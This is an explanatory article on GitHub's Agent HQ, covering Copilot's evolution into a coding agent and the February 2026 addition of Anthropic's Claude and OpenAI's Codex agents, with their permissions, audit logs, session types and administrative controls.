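# Claude and Codex coding agents in GitHub's Agent HQ (February 2026)

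## GitHub, Copilot and coding agents before October 2025

GitHub is a website where programmers store software, keep its history and work on it together. Microsoft has owned it since 2018. By October 2025 more than 180 million developers used it, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Universe 2025* (2025). GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that began in 2021 as a tool for completing lines of code. By 2025 Copilot included a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task, reads and edits code, runs commands and tests, and returns a proposed change.

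On 4 February 2026 GitHub began letting paying Copilot customers run the coding agents Claude, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, alongside its own. Both companies sell coding tools that compete with Copilot. Their agents run inside Agent HQ, GitHub's tools for assigning, tracking and governing agents, and follow much the same steps as a human programmer fixing a bug on GitHub.

### How a bug fix passes through GitHub

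Suppose the checkout page of a small online shop rejects discount codes that customers type in lower case. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which Microsoft's *What is GitHub?* defines as containing all of a project's files and each file's revision history. Git, an open-source program for tracking changes in text files, records this history.

Someone in customer support notices the problem and opens an issue, which is a written report attached to the repository with its own discussion thread. The team assigns the issue to Ana, one of its programmers.

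Ana first creates a branch, which GitHub's glossary defines as a parallel version of the repository, so the shop's main code stays unchanged. On the branch, she changes the line that compares codes, adds a test that enters a code in lower case, and saves her work as commits. A commit is a recorded change with an ID, an author and a time. She then pushes the commits, which uploads them to GitHub, where her colleagues can see them.

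Next Ana opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main code, with a short summary and a link to the issue. Under GitHub's recommended routine, she could have opened it earlier as a draft to get comments on unfinished work. A colleague reads the changed lines and asks whether a stray space before the code causes the same failure. It does, so Ana pushes another commit, and the pull request updates automatically.

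Meanwhile GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, tests the proposal. A file in the repository describes a workflow, which lists the jobs to run when a certain event happens. According to GitHub's documentation, the event can be a new pull request, and each job runs on a runner, a server that handles one job at a time. GitHub says its own Linux and Windows runners are virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Ana's team has one job that builds the shop and runs all its tests. If a test fails, the failure appears on the pull request.

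The team can also protect its main branch, so that nobody can merge a change until the tests pass and a colleague approves. Once both have happened, Ana merges the fix into the main code, and GitHub automatically closes the linked issue. If another programmer had edited the same line in the meantime, Ana would have faced a merge conflict, and someone would have had to choose between the two versions before merging.

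### Copilot from code completion to coding agent

On 29 June 2021, GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot with a limited number of places. As a programmer wrote, Copilot used the surrounding code to suggest the rest of a line or a whole function. The programmer still had to open the branch, run the tests and answer the reviewer. The suggestions came from Codex, an OpenAI model. Public source code made up a much larger share of Codex's training data than of the data used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time.

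*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described the Codex model the following month. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the paper, had by then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Copilot came out more than a year before ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called Copilot the first widely used tool built on a large language model in *Bringing developer choice to Copilot*. In 2023, GitHub added a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. Every model GitHub names in its account of Copilot's first three years came from OpenAI.

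At GitHub's Universe conference at the end of October 2024, the company's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* announced that Copilot would offer Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with two new OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Individual developers could pick a model, while companies decided which models their staff could use. GitHub said it was offering the choice because different models had become good at different programming tasks. Users could choose models first in the chat window, and GitHub promised to extend the choice to other parts of Copilot. Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive at the time, later told staff in a memo published by GitHub that Copilot had been the first Microsoft product to offer models from several companies.

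GitHub (2025) released the coding agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025, which let customers use it before GitHub declared it finished. GitHub called it Copilot coding agent and later renamed it Copilot cloud agent. Ana could have used it to assign the discount-code issue to Copilot the same way her team had assigned it to her.

As GitHub described the process at launch, the agent then adds an eyes emoji to the issue and starts a virtual machine on GitHub Actions. It copies the repository onto that machine, searches the code for the relevant parts and begins to edit. It runs the project's tests before it uploads anything. It pushes commits to a draft pull request as it goes, and a session log shows its reasoning and steps. When it has finished, it asks Ana for a review. If she asks for a change in a comment, the agent starts work again.

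GitHub Actions supplies the machine on which the agent works, and it also runs the repository's own workflows, such as the job that tests Ana's pull requests. By default, those workflows do not start on the agent's pull request until a person approves them, so that person can look at the code first.

GitHub also lets the agent push only to branches it has created, so it cannot push to the main branch. The agent can reach only a short list of internet addresses, which the customer can edit. Where a repository requires an approving review, the person who gave the agent the task cannot approve the result, which prevents a programmer from writing code through the agent and approving it alone.

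GitHub recommended the agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". Tests matter because an agent working unattended checks its changes mainly by running them. In a repository with few tests, it can break something without detecting it.

At first, only customers on two of the more expensive plans, Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise, could use the agent. GitHub extended it to every paid plan on 25 September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025), although administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans still had to switch it on.

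Copilot also had other agents by then. Agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also edits files and runs commands, but normally on the programmer's own computer while the programmer watches. Copilot CLI, which works in the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), entered public preview in September 2025. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension* announced that an older terminal tool would stop working on 25 October.

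### Model, harness and agent

A coding agent is a model running in a harness. A model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The harness is the software that lets it do so. It sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to read the file that handles discount codes. The harness reads the file and sends the contents back. The model then requests an edit, the harness makes it, and the exchange continues until the model reports that the work is complete.

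The same model can therefore run in competing agents. On 30 September 2025, GitHub automatically moved individual subscribers' agents to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in public preview for Copilot coding agent* (2025). Companies that did not enable it stayed on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Four months before GitHub offered Claude as an agent, a programmer who assigned an issue to Copilot already had an Anthropic model writing the code. The agent was still Copilot because GitHub had built the harness, including its tools, branch rules and internet limits.

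OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reproduces part of a harness, the standing instructions for OpenAI's own agent. The model must commit its changes without creating new branches or altering existing commits. It must also follow any file named AGENTS.md, in which a team can write down its coding conventions and test commands. If such a file lists checks, the model must run all of them, even after a change to the documentation. Copilot's agent, by contrast, creates a new branch for each pull request.

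It is less clear how much the harness matters. OpenAI trained the model behind its agent on real coding tasks, so that it would keep running tests until they passed and write changes in the style that human reviewers prefer. A company that makes both the model and the harness can fit one to the other, which is a reason to want Anthropic's or OpenAI's own agent even when Copilot offers the same model. But OpenAI also reported strong results from its model without AGENTS.md files or custom supporting software, which suggests that a good model can work well with a fairly plain harness.

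### Two meanings of Codex and of Claude

OpenAI has used the name Codex for different kinds of products. The 2021 Codex was the model behind the first Copilot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), OpenAI withdrew it on 23 March 2023 with less than a week's notice and pointed users to GPT-3.5.

OpenAI reused the Codex name two years later for an agent. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025), OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal, on 16 April 2025, and a Codex agent that works in OpenAI's cloud on 16 May. The cloud agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model adapted for software engineering. In its safety document for the launch, OpenAI (2025) uses "Codex" for the agent and "codex-1" for the model. The Codex that GitHub added in February 2026 is the agent, which shares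 little beyond its name with the model Copilot first used.

"Claude" is also ambiguous. It is Anthropic's name for its whole family of models, including the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Copilot users could pick from 2024. Anthropic called its coding agent Claude Code, but GitHub would list its Anthropic agent as Claude. A Copilot customer in 2026 could therefore see "Claude" in both a menu of models and a menu of agents, and the choice between them affected which company's harness was used.

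### Using outside agents with GitHub in autumn 2025

Programmers could use these agents on code stored on GitHub before GitHub itself offered them. With the Codex cloud agent, a programmer connected a GitHub account to ChatGPT, typed a task in the sidebar and clicked "Code". Codex loaded the repository into an isolated machine and worked for one to 30 minutes. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put the usual wait at eight to ten minutes. At launch the machine had no internet access during the task; OpenAI made access optional in June. The programmer then read the changes and test results, and could ask for revisions or open a pull request on GitHub. The agent was at first open only to customers on ChatGPT's more expensive plans, such as the $200-a-month Pro plan, and reached the $20 Plus plan on 3 June.

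Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, ran mainly in the terminal. It edited the programmer's local copy of the repository and ran the tests there. The programmer then pushed the branch and opened the pull request, or asked Claude Code to do so. Anthropic also offered a version for GitHub Actions, which let a team mention Claude in an issue comment and get a proposed change back. The team had to set up the workflow and pay Anthropic separately.

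Cursor, made by the company Anysphere, was a code editor built on the open-source code of VS Code, with an added agent that could use models from several makers. It also had background agents, which copied a repository from GitHub to a cloud machine and pushed their work back on a new branch.

In each case the work came back to GitHub as a branch or a pull request, and reviewers could treat it like Ana's. Getting to that point was awkward because a team that used both Codex and Claude Code had to pay for two subscriptions and manage two sets of permissions. It also had to check two places to see what its agents were doing, both separate from Copilot's session logs.

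### GitHub's place inside Microsoft

When Microsoft completed its $7.5 billion purchase of GitHub in October 2018, it promised that GitHub would "operate independently, and remain an open platform" (Microsoft, 2018). It gave GitHub its own chief executive, Nat Friedman, and Dohmke succeeded him in 2021.

GitHub's independence shrank in 2025. In January, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a new engineering division under Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive (*Introducing CoreAI*, 2025). CoreAI combined Microsoft's developer tools and its AI platform, and Nadella also assigned it to build out GitHub Copilot.

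On 11 August Dohmke said he would leave to found a company. According to Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), Microsoft decided not to replace him and divided his responsibilities among its executives. Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, took charge of GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, would report to Asha Sharma, who ran the AI platform.

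The August reorganization changed less than Axios implied by describing GitHub as largely independent until then. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025) pointed out that Dohmke already reported to Liuson, who reported to Parikh, the head of CoreAI. GitHub's chief executive had therefore reported indirectly to Parikh since January. In August GitHub lost the one executive responsible for the whole company, and its product chief began reporting to Parikh. Dohmke stayed until the end of the year to help with the handover, so he was still at GitHub when it announced Agent HQ in October.

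## October 2025: GitHub announces Agent HQ

GitHub announced Agent HQ on 28 October 2025 at its annual Universe conference in San Francisco. In *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025), Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, promised that customers would be able to run coding agents from several companies on GitHub and manage them together.

Agent HQ is the name for a group of features rather than a single application. Some are pages on github.com, some are in the VS Code editor, and some are settings that only a company's administrators see. TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* called it a "strategy and tool set", most of it in preview. Microsoft called Agent HQ an "open ecosystem". Ashley (2025), in *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe*, called it a workspace in one passage and a control plane in another, although GitHub uses "control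 plane" only for the administrators' part.

That week, customers got much of the software for managing agents but only one of the third-party agents, which was available only in a test version of VS Code.

### The agents GitHub promised

GitHub said that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI would arrive "over the coming months". Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. GitHub added "and more" to the list and gave no date for any single agent. Neowin's *GitHub launches Agent HQ* (2025) reported that developers would be able to assign issues to Codex on GitHub before the end of the year, but they could not do so until February 2026.

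Customers would get the agents as part of a paid Copilot subscription, so a team would no longer need a separate contract with each company. GitHub did not say in the announcement how an outside agent's work would count against a subscription's usage limits.

In the announcement, Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said Claude would pick up issues, create branches, commit code and respond to pull requests. Kathy Korevec of Google Labs said Jules, Google's coding agent, would become a "native assignee", meaning a team could assign it an issue as it would a colleague. Alexander Embiricos, who led the Codex product at OpenAI, wanted to bring it to the millions of developers on GitHub and VS Code. The announcement had no comment from Cognition or xAI.

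GitHub had said that support for Jules and Devin would come later, but some readers thought it was already available. In mid-November, *GitHub Agent HQ Brings Agent Governance, Third-Party Support* (Sanfilippo, 2025), a report for Microsoft customers, listed both as agents that Agent HQ supported.

### The first step: Codex in VS Code Insiders

The exception was Codex, which GitHub (2025) made available to Copilot Pro+ subscribers in VS Code Insiders. Insiders is an early version of the editor that VS Code's own developers use every day. Programmers can install it alongside the ordinary version and try features before they are released to everyone.

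OpenAI already had a Codex extension for VS Code, but GitHub Copilot now handled the account and billing. VS Code's *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (2025) explained that a subscriber could install the extension and sign in with Copilot, without needing an OpenAI account. OpenAI still supplied the harness, while Copilot handled every call to the model and applied its usual rate limits.

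Codex also appeared in Agent Sessions, a new list in the editor's side bar that showed it next to Copilot's sessions in the editor, in the terminal and in the cloud. The programmer could click from one session to another. This was the closest GitHub came that week to managing agents from different companies in one place. But the programmer had to start Codex from the editor and could not yet assign it an issue on github.com, the way Krieger and Korevec described for Claude and Jules.

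The initial limit to Pro+ subscribers applied only to Codex, although SiliconANGLE's *GitHub tackles vibe coding chaos with a control center* (2025) reported that it applied to all of Agent HQ.

### Mission control

Mission control is the part of Agent HQ where programmers assign work to agents, steer them and follow their progress. GitHub described it as a consistent interface across the web, phones, VS Code and the terminal. The web version released on 28 October handled only tasks for GitHub's own agent, according to GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025).

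Suppose Ana, the programmer at the online shop, gives the discount-code issue to Copilot. Previously, she would have moved between pages to follow the agent's work and corrected it by commenting on its pull request. In mission control, she can read the session log beside the changed files. If she sees Copilot fixing the checkout page but not the shopping basket, she can type an instruction while the session is running. Copilot takes it into account once it finishes its current step, such as a test run. She can also open the session in VS Code Insiders and finish the work herself.

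GitHub said users could choose from "a fleet of agents" and have them work in parallel. On github.com in October, users could do this only by running several Copilot tasks at once, perhaps with different custom instructions. SiliconANGLE described a more ambitious use, in which a team gives every supported agent the same task and compares the results. Teams could not do this on github.com until GitHub added agents from other companies.

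### The control plane and agent identity

The agent control plane is for administrators. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) described a single settings area for a company's AI policies, with a list of every agent session in the company over the previous 24 hours. Administrators could filter the list by agent type and by whether a task was running, complete or cancelled. They could also approve or exclude outside tools that connect to VS Code Insiders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced for linking AI systems to other software. Sanfilippo recommended the control plane but called it "fledgling". It left preview on 26 February 2026, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026).

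GitHub also announced "identity features" that would let a company manage an agent's access much as it manages a developer's. The clearest example was in the audit log, which records who did what in a company's repositories. If Copilot opens a pull request at Ana's request, the log entry marks the actor as an agent and names Ana as the person it acted for. Other entries show when a session starts, finishes or fails. Without this record, a company that finds a harmful change could struggle to tell whether a person or an agent made it, and at whose request.

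Partner agents were to work under the same restrictions as Copilot. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's product chief, told VentureBeat that Copilot's agent used a "very locked down" access token and that GitHub was providing its security controls to the other agents too (*GitHub's Agent HQ aims to solve enterprises' biggest AI coding problem*, 2025).

### When tests run on an agent's branch

Daigle's list of new features included "branch controls" for choosing when to run continuous integration (CI) on agent-written code. CI includes automated jobs like the one that tests Ana's pull requests.

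GitHub already required a person's approval before these jobs ran on Copilot's changes, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets that a bad change could expose. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow files. The drawback is that nobody sees the results of the repository's own checks until someone clicks the approval button.

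Daigle did not explain what the new controls would let a team change. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip the approval, but approval remained the default (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

### Plan mode and AGENTS.md

Plan mode makes Copilot ask questions and write a plan before it writes code. The VS Code team gave the example of a programmer who types "add drag and drop" without saying where or with which library. The plan agent asks about the missing details and recommends libraries, with reasons. Once the agent has enough information, the programmer can read the full plan or click a button to start the work, either on the programmer's computer or with an agent in the cloud.

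A question at this stage about stray spaces in discount codes might have saved Ana's team a round of review. Plan mode can help in this way only if the model detects what the request leaves out. The VS Code team advised users to try several models, and found Claude models especially good at identifying missing context and unusual cases. Plan mode and Codex were at first available only in VS Code Insiders.

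The announcement also presented AGENTS.md files, with "prefer this logger" as a sample instruction. OpenAI's Codex had used the format since May, though TechTarget called it new. Copilot's cloud agent had read the files since August, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). The VS Code release of 9 October also read them by default, according to VS Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025).

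The new feature was custom agents, which Daigle's post conflated with AGENTS.md. An AGENTS.md file gives general instructions for work in a repository. A custom agent is a specialist version of Copilot with its own instructions and choice of tools. For example, a custom agent might check web pages against the team's design rules. Teams defined custom agents in a separate folder, `.github/agents` (GitHub, 2025). The agents worked on github.com and in the terminal at first, and support for VS Code was planned.

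A team using both Copilot and Codex could write down its test commands once, in an AGENTS.md file that both agents could read. Custom agents, however, were a Copilot setting.

### Quality checks and usage figures

Two of the October releases check code. The first, GitHub Code Quality, looks for code that is unreliable or hard to maintain, whether a person or an agent wrote it. It uses CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known patterns of error without running the program. It started with rules for six programming languages, including Java, Python and JavaScript (GitHub, 2025). Code Quality comments on the pull request and offers a fix from Copilot. In an example GitHub (2026) published when the product left preview in July 2026, Code Quality flags a useless comparison in a line of JavaScript and offers a button to replace it.

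Daigle said Code Quality gave companies an overview of all their repositories, including test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). But that day's release note listed company-wide dashboards and test coverage under "coming soon".

The other release added checks to Copilot's own agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes how the agent scans its new code with CodeQL for security flaws, looks up any new outside packages in a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches for passwords or keys left in the code. The agent also asks Copilot for a code review. If the checks find a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. Human reviewers should therefore see fewer simple mistakes, though one part of Copilot is reviewing the work of another.

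The metrics dashboard tracks how much a company's staff use Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* (2025) listed daily and weekly users, the share of developers using agents, lines of code added and deleted, and the models and languages in use. These figures measure activity, though GitHub said the dashboard showed Copilot's "impact". A team that accepts twice as many lines of code is not necessarily finishing more work. Sanfilippo pointed out that customers would have to work out the return on their spending themselves. The dashboard left preview in February 2026, as GitHub announced in *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026).

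Who could use each part that week depended mainly on the customer's plan:

| Part of the announcement | State in the week of 28 October 2025 | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control on github.com | Released | Everyone with access to Copilot's cloud agent |
| Security and quality checks in Copilot's agent | Released | All paid Copilot plans |
| Custom agents | Released, except in VS Code | Copilot users |
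| Codex in VS Code | Insiders build only | Copilot Pro+ |
| Plan mode | Insiders build only | Copilot users |
| Agent control plane | Public preview | GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers with Copilot |
| Code Quality | Public preview | GitHub Team and Enterprise Cloud |
| Metrics dashboard | Public preview, off by default | GitHub Enterprise customers with Copilot |
| Outside agents on github.com | Promised | Paid Copilot plans |

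### Reactions at the conference and after

According to TechTarget, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the Universe keynote that developers needed tools and working practices for agents, because without them the result could be "super chaotic". He feared that progress would stall "if we don't understand how to deal with the errors these models generate". Daigle made a similar case for Agent HQ, telling CNBC that developers had too many separate ways to start work with agents.

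Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that GitHub was treating agents as "first-class collaborators" alongside human developers. But she thought most companies were at the earliest stage of using them. Few had decided how to govern agents, who was accountable for their work or how to measure it. The control plane could record that Copilot had acted for Ana, but her employer still had to decide who was responsible for a bad change.

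Norton was more positive about the metrics dashboard. She thought it moved beyond counting users towards measures such as cost and team productivity, but GitHub's list of metrics for the October preview included neither.

Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy, another research firm, saw GitHub's reach as its main advantage. GitHub had gained 36 million developers in a year, and Andersen said no other company had a comparable base. The partners impressed him less. Most sold language models and wanted to win over developers, and he asked what GitHub could offer business software companies such as SAP and Salesforce. That question hardly matters to a programmer choosing between Claude and Codex, but it matters more to a company that wants to manage all its agents through GitHub, including those that work with its accounts or sales records.

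The research firm RedMonk, whose clients include GitHub and Microsoft, wrote in *GitHub in 2025* (2025) that none of the announcements matched the scale of the original Copilot launch. It judged that they did more to raise the minimum developers could expect from their tools than to extend what the best tools could do. It also thought GitHub's timing was good, since corporate buyers had begun to watch their budgets and wanted fewer suppliers.

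Attendees told the research firm Forrester that their plans for agents were mostly aspirations, and one described working with agents as a "trust fall". Scott Gainous, who ran engineering at the hiring-software company Hireology, was further along. He told TechTarget that his team had recently paused its use of Copilot and was leaning towards Claude Code after comparing benchmark results. He said Agent HQ "could very well swing us back" to Copilot.

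## February 2026: Claude and Codex enter public preview

On 4 February 2026, just over three months after the Universe conference, GitHub released Claude and Codex as coding agents in public preview. The preview was open to Copilot customers on the Pro+ plan for individuals and the Enterprise plan for companies. They could start the agents on github.com, in the GitHub Mobile app, or in VS Code from version 1.109, which came out the same day, and did not need a subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI. Each session used one premium request, the unit in which GitHub then charged for advanced Copilot use. TechRadar reported in *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* that formal pricing would come later.

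In GitHub's *Pick your agent*, product chief Mario Rodriguez argued for the release. He said programmers who use several AI tools lose time copying the background of a task from one to the next. An agent that works inside GitHub already has the code and the issue, and it submits its changes as a draft pull request that the team reviews like any other.

Some of what GitHub had announced in October was still missing. Rodriguez wrote that support in Copilot CLI was "coming soon" and that access would expand to more Copilot plans. GitHub was still working with Google, Cognition and xAI on their agents.

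Three weeks later, on 26 February, GitHub extended the preview to Copilot Pro, the basic paid plan for individuals, and Copilot Business. All four paid plans then included Claude and Codex.

The agent control plane left preview on the same day. By then, GitHub had added a search by agent, so an administrator could, for example, list only Claude's sessions. It had also removed the list's 1,000-record limit. The list covered cloud sessions, and GitHub said fuller coverage of VS Code and Copilot CLI would come later.

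### Switching the agents on

In the settings for Copilot's own coding agent, Pro and Pro+ subscribers choose which repositories agents may work in, then switch on Claude, Codex or both.

Companies had to enable the agents at two levels, the enterprise and the organization. On GitHub, an enterprise is a company-wide account that contains one or more organizations, which own the repositories. GitHub told administrators to open "Enterprise AI Controls", go to the Agents tab and enable each agent under "Partner Agents". They then had to enable the agents again under the same heading in the organization's settings, which was under Copilot and "Coding agent". A company could therefore approve Codex at the enterprise level but let only one of its organizations use it.

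Turning on an agent also installs a GitHub App, which is software with its own identity on GitHub. Claude's is called "anthropic code agent" and Codex's "openai code agent". According to GitHub's documentation on third-party agents, these apps' actions appear in the audit log, but the apps themselves are missing from the account's list of installed apps. An administrator who checks only that list could conclude that no outside agent has access.

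The switches also covered only sessions that ran on GitHub, not those that ran on a programmer's own computer through VS Code. Staff at a company that left Claude off in its enterprise settings could still run it in the editor, where a separate VS Code setting controlled it. According to GitHub's page on Codex, Copilot's model policies do not govern which models OpenAI's Codex extension for VS Code offers. Rodriguez had written that administrators could define which agents and models their companies permitted, but that was only partly true for work in the editor.

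By December 2026, VS Code had begun blocking local Claude and Codex sessions at companies that manage Copilot's settings centrally, unless an administrator explicitly allowed them, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*.

### One session, from issue to pull request

Suppose a customer of the online shop reports that a discount code still works several hours after it should have expired. A colleague opens an issue, and Ana selects Claude in the Assignees menu, as she would select a person. She could instead have typed the task into the repository's Agents tab and clicked the Copilot icon in the text box to pick an agent, or done the same on her phone. She could also have assigned the issue to several agents at once. She could not choose which Claude model did the work on github.com until GitHub (2026) added that option on 14 April.

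GitHub now starts a temporary machine on GitHub Actions, as it does for Copilot. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes what Copilot can do on such a machine. According to GitHub's documentation, the same protections and limitations apply to Claude and Codex. The agent can change only the repository in which Ana started the task. It works on one branch and opens one pull request. The session stops after 59 minutes, even if the agent has not finished, and no setting can extend it. GitHub advises customers to split larger jobs into smaller tasks.

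Claude searches the shop's code for the comparison between the expiry time and the current time. It finds that the comparison ignores time zones, corrects it and runs the tests. Copilot's branch limits apply to Claude too, so a mistake at this stage stays out of the shop's main code.

Ana can read the session log while Claude works, but she cannot steer a third-party agent during the session as she can Copilot, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. If she sees Claude rewriting the whole checkout page, she can wait for the result or click "Stop session", which shuts down the run on GitHub Actions and keeps any commits Claude has already pushed. The lack of steering hardly matters for a small, well-described bug, but on a vague task Ana might lose most of an hour to a misunderstanding she could have cleared up in one sentence with Copilot.

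When Claude finishes, it asks Ana to review its draft pull request. She sees that the new test covers only customers in the shop's own time zone, so she asks for a second test in a comment that begins with "@claude". Claude then updates the pull request. She would write "@codex" if she were working with Codex. Ana can also assign an agent to a pull request that is already open, using the Assignees menu there.

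A "View session" button on the pull request opens an overview and a detailed log. If a reviewer wonders why Claude changed a second file, the log may show that a test failed there after the first edit. As with Copilot's work, someone other than Ana then gives any required approval, and the team merges the fix.

### Whose software runs

GitHub provides the machine, the permissions and the pull request, but it did not write the harnesses. In VS Code, GitHub (2026) connected Copilot to Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (software development kit), a package of code that programmers can build into their own products. The kit contains the harness behind Claude Code. VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) promised the same prompts, tools and overall architecture as other products built on the kit. The models came from the customer's Copilot subscription.

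Codex works similarly. GitHub says the agent on github.com and the VS Code integration both use OpenAI's Codex SDK. Users can pay for either with a Copilot subscription. GitHub did not name the SDK for Claude on github.com in its February announcements. VS Code's guide to third-party agents, which covers local and cloud sessions, says in general terms that the agents use the provider's SDK and harness.

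In the editor, a programmer who picks the Claude agent, rather than a Claude model in Copilot, gets Anthropic's own commands. `/init` creates a CLAUDE.md file with standing notes about the project, and `/security-review` checks changes for security flaws before the programmer submits them. VS Code 1.109 also made its own agent read CLAUDE.md files and several other Claude settings, so a team that had already written instructions for Claude Code could use them with Copilot without copying them.

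The models run on other companies' servers as well as Microsoft's. GitHub's page on model hosting lists OpenAI and GitHub's own Azure infrastructure as hosts for the OpenAI models. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Google Cloud host the Claude models. When Ana gives Claude a task, the harness runs on a GitHub Actions machine, but the model that determines each step may run in the cloud of one of Microsoft's main competitors. Copilot's content filters still check prompts and answers for harmful material and, if the customer chooses, for code that matches public code.

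GitHub has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which neither retains customer data, and its agreements with all the hosts of Claude rule out training on it. The retention agreement with Anthropic covers finished features but not some still in preview, such as tool search, which helps a Claude model find the right tool in a long list. VS Code 1.109 switched tool search on for Anthropic models. Anthropic also keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5, a newer model that Copilot offers, to detect harmful use. Companies on the Business and Enterprise plans have to enable that model before their staff can use it.

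### What an agent can read

GitHub said Claude, Codex and Copilot could all use the repository's code and history, its issues and pull requests, its instructions and policies, and Copilot Memory. By default, Copilot's agent can access only the repository where the user starts the task, but a team can connect other sources through MCP.

Copilot's content exclusion setting lets administrators make it ignore certain files, but GitHub warns that the cloud agent does not follow this setting and can both read and change the excluded files. Third-party agents share the cloud agent's limitations, so Claude and Codex may still be able to access a folder that a company has hidden from Copilot's chat. The company can instead keep the agents out of the whole repository.

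Copilot Memory stores facts that Copilot has inferred about a repository, such as how to build the program or name files. GitHub (2026) opened it to all paid plans on 15 January as an opt-in feature. GitHub (2026) gave the example of a project whose log files all have the date in their names. Copilot's code reviewer detects the pattern while checking a pull request and stores it. When the coding agent later builds a new part of the program, it retrieves the stored fact and names its log files the same way, without anyone explaining the rule.

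Old facts could do harm if the code has changed, so Copilot stores each fact with references to the code that supports it and checks those references against the current branch before relying on the fact. This check is especially useful because Copilot may also pick up facts from pull requests closed without merging. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. Copilot creates facts only from the activity of users with write access, and can use them only in the same repository.

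It is unclear whether Claude and Codex use this store. GitHub advertised "shared memory" for all three agents on 26 February, but its documentation lists only Copilot's cloud agent, Copilot code review and Copilot CLI as users of Copilot Memory. The documentation may be incomplete, or GitHub may have promised too much in the announcement.

In February the answer made little difference to many customers because Memory was off unless someone had enabled it. GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers on 4 March (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026), but companies still needed an administrator to allow it. If Ana wants Claude to follow the shop's rule for handling time zones, she would do better to put it in the repository's instruction files than to rely on Copilot Memory having stored it.

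### Local, background and cloud sessions in VS Code

On github.com, every session runs in the cloud. At launch, VS Code offered three types of session, which differed in where the agent ran and what it could affect. VS Code's *Your Home for Multi-Agent Development* (2026) recommended local sessions for work the programmer wants to steer, and the other two types for tasks an agent can do unattended.

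| Session type | Where the agent runs | Where it makes changes | Agents in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The programmer's computer | In the files the programmer has open | Copilot, Claude and Codex |
| Background | The programmer's computer | In a separate working copy | Copilot only |
| Cloud | A temporary machine on GitHub Actions | On a branch on GitHub | Copilot, Claude and Codex |

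Claude was new as a local agent, while local Codex still required OpenAI's extension and a Pro+ subscription, as it had in October. VS Code's announcement listed no such requirement for Claude. GitHub extended the cloud agents to cheaper plans on 26 February, but local Codex still requires Pro+, according to VS Code's guide. A Pro subscriber can therefore send Codex a task in the cloud but cannot run it locally on the same subscription.

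Background sessions use a Git worktree, a second working copy of the repository in its own folder. An agent can change the checkout page there while Ana edits the same page in the main folder, and neither overwrites the other's work. These sessions were limited to Copilot because they hand the task to Copilot CLI, according to VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). Someone who wanted Claude or Codex to work unattended had to use the cloud.

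The menu for starting a session made the distinction harder to see. Version 1.109 listed Claude beside Local, Background and Cloud, as if it were a fourth place to work, but choosing it started a local session. To run Claude on GitHub's servers, a programmer had to choose Cloud and then pick Claude from a second menu, which listed partner agents. A programmer could also use the first menu to hand off a session in progress, for example to plan a change locally and then have a cloud agent carry it out.

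A local agent can do more damage than a cloud agent, because it works on the programmer's own machine. The release notes for VS Code 1.109 warned that agents have the same permissions as the user's account. The release introduced an experimental sandbox that confines an agent's terminal commands to the project folder and blocks their internet access, but it had no effect on Windows.

Claude's local sessions have their own controls, including three modes. In one, Claude only presents a plan. In another, it asks before each change, and in the third, it edits freely and leaves the programmer to check the result. VS Code also has a setting that skips all of Claude's permission checks. The guide says to use this setting only in an isolated environment without internet access.

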